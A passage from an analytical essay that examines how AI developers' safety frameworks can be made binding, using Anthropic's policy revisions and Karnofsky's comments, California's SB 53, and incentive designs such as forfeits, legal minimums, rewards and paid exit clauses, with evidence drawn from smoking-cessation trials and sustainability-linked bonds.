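No AI developer has faced a large forfeit for breaking its safety framework, but Anthropic's old policy put similar pressure on its staff. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare its models below the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have required a slowdown or a pause. He does not think this led the company to make any unreasonable judgments. Williams and Freund describe a related problem with the policy's exception for competitors. The exception could have let Anthropic go ahead with a risky model, but the company would then have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the danger.

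A forfeit of $20 billion would add to this pressure. Leaving the decision to an outside panel would help, but developers would still have an incentive to write an easier threshold. When Anthropic announced the new policy, it explained that it could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's spirit.

Karnofsky comes close to confirming the model's main prediction. He had expected Anthropic to revise its first policy freely, and he writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design from the start if he had known that people would treat a loosening as dishonourable. The penalty he has in mind is a loss of goodwill, not money, but the reasoning is the same. One critic replied in the comments that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so directly, which would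 have been a weaker but more honest promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) is cautiously worded. Its roadmap goals are not "hard commitments", and it requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that could automate AI research and omits important information. Karnofsky admits that this threshold should ideally have been lower, but he was comfortable with a late commitment because the company was less likely to regret it, much as borrowers prefer late target dates. Meanwhile, Anthropic has been seeking outside reviews that the policy does not require.

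Some promises carry much less risk for the company that makes them. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or to board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. A developer controls its own staffing and board meetings, so it could stake money on such promises without worrying about what its rivals do. But it might meet the staffing target and still fail to make its models safe.

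### Did California's law weaken developers' promises?

SB 53 made published frameworks enforceable in California from January 2026. It lists the subjects a framework must cover but mostly lets the developer decide how strict to be, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Anthropic covers its duties under SB 53 in a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. In a footnote to its voluntary policy, it says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves legal definitions to the compliance documents. This separation probably means Anthropic can't be fined under SB 53 for missing the more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy. Anthropic says it wants that policy to focus on its most important safety measures instead of covering every legal obligation. That is plausible, since a policy written to satisfy several laws would be long and hard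 to follow.

The dates also suggest that SB 53 did not cause Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. It dropped the promise less than two months after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the law. The fines are tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. The law may still have influenced the decision to keep two documents, because being found to have broken it could cost the company far more in lawsuits and lost contracts than the fine.

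Anthropic's example can't show whether other developers also became more cautious. Most of their frameworks were already vague when Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The law can't have caused that vagueness, but it gives developers a reason to keep it. OpenAI, for instance, defended a release in February 2026 by calling its framework ambiguous, which it couldn't have done if the framework had been clearer.

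A good test would compare each framework before and after the law, counting the changes from "will" to "may" and the numerical limits removed. It would also need to make the same comparison for developers too small for the law to cover, since companies might have changed their wording for other reasons.

### A legal minimum

The most direct way to stop developers from promising less is to set a legal minimum. Suppose the developer in the model would forfeit $70 billion for breaking a promise and must promise a delay of at least six weeks. It promises exactly six weeks and always keeps the promise, because even when rivals are level, the delay costs it $60 billion, which is less than the forfeit. The average delay rises from two weeks to six. But the developer is about $2.2 billion worse off than if it could promise nothing, so it has a strong reason to lobby against the law.

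Lawmakers would also have to know what to require. A legal minimum works well for simple steps, such as publishing a report or letting an outside evaluator test a model before release, but less well where nobody knows which safeguards will be enough. Developers may treat the minimum as all that anyone expects of them.

A minimum could instead rise with the best practice in the industry. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if the safeguard is significantly better and matching it would cost no more than it cost the competitor. A law could apply a similar rule to every large developer. When one company adopted a new safeguard, its rivals would then have to follow, so going first would be less of a disadvantage.

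### Rewards for stricter promises

People accept rewards much more readily than the risk of a loss. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) randomly assigned 2,538 American smokers to different schemes. Some could earn about $800 by quitting. Others had to deposit $150, which they would get back along with $650 if they quit. The pure reward was accepted by 90% of those offered it, compared with 13.7% of those asked for a deposit. After six months, 15.7% of the reward groups had stopped smoking, against 10.2% of the deposit groups and 6% of those offered neither.

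But deposits worked better for the people willing to make them. Among the roughly one in seven who would have accepted either scheme, Halpern and colleagues estimate that the deposit raised the success rate by 13 percentage points more than the reward did. A government that wanted many developers to take part might therefore offer a reward and add a forfeit for those willing to accept one.

Rewards also change which promises companies make. Some sustainability-linked bonds lower the interest rate when the borrower meets its target. Ul Haq and Doumbia found that the target dates for these bonds fell about a third of the way through the bond's term on average, compared with more than halfway for bonds with a penalty. A company that expects a reward wants to collect it early, though an early target isn't necessarily hard to meet.

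For AI developers, the reward could be a government contract or a lower insurance fee. It should depend on keeping the promise, not just on making it. In the model with a $10 billion forfeit, an extra $1.3 billion reward for promising a twelve-week delay would persuade the developer to make that promise instead of a six-week one. But the developer would then keep its promise only 40% of the time, so the average delay would fall from 5.4 weeks to 4.8.

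### Forfeits that grow with time

A forfeit can also discourage strict promises if it is the same for small failures as for large ones. If a developer loses $100 million for publishing a report even one day late, it may promise the report for October even though it expects to finish in July. A forfeit that grows with the delay, such as $1 million a day, would let it promise July with little risk.

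Sustainability-linked bonds have the opposite problem, because the total penalty is smaller when the target date is later. A fixed sum due on the target date would remove most of the incentive to choose a late date.

The forfeit could also start small and rise each year that the promise remains in force. This would give the developer time to learn what keeping the promise requires before the forfeit becomes large. But a developer that looks ahead will consider the later, larger forfeits when it words the promise, so the low starting sum may not lead it to promise more. A short-sighted developer may promise too much and then press for a change, as Anthropic's staff did when the higher thresholds approached.

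### A way out at a fixed price

Developers might promise more if they could limit their worst-case loss. Suppose the developer in the model faces a $70 billion forfeit but can cancel its promise for $10 billion if an independent panel confirms that a rival has drawn level. With this exit, it promises a six-week delay instead of a two-week one and keeps its word 90% of the time, so the average delay rises from 2 weeks to 5.4. But the developer won't delay at all when a rival is level, which may be when the public most wants it to.

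Getting out of a commitment early must not cost too little. About 70% of sustainability-linked bonds let the borrower repay early, before any penalty takes effect, according to BloombergNEF's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact*. Ul Haq and Doumbia looked at bonds whose interest rate rises if the borrower misses a target, and found that the extra charge for repaying early averaged about 0.15 percentage points, roughly half the average penalty of 0.31. A borrower that expects to miss its target can therefore save money by repaying early.

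Anthropic could have used its old exception for competitors without paying anything. Karnofsky doubts that using it would have alarmed anyone. He thinks other developers would have learned that they could drop a promise once it became inconvenient. Having to pay $10 billion would make a developer hesitate before using such an exception, even if nobody else was paying attention.
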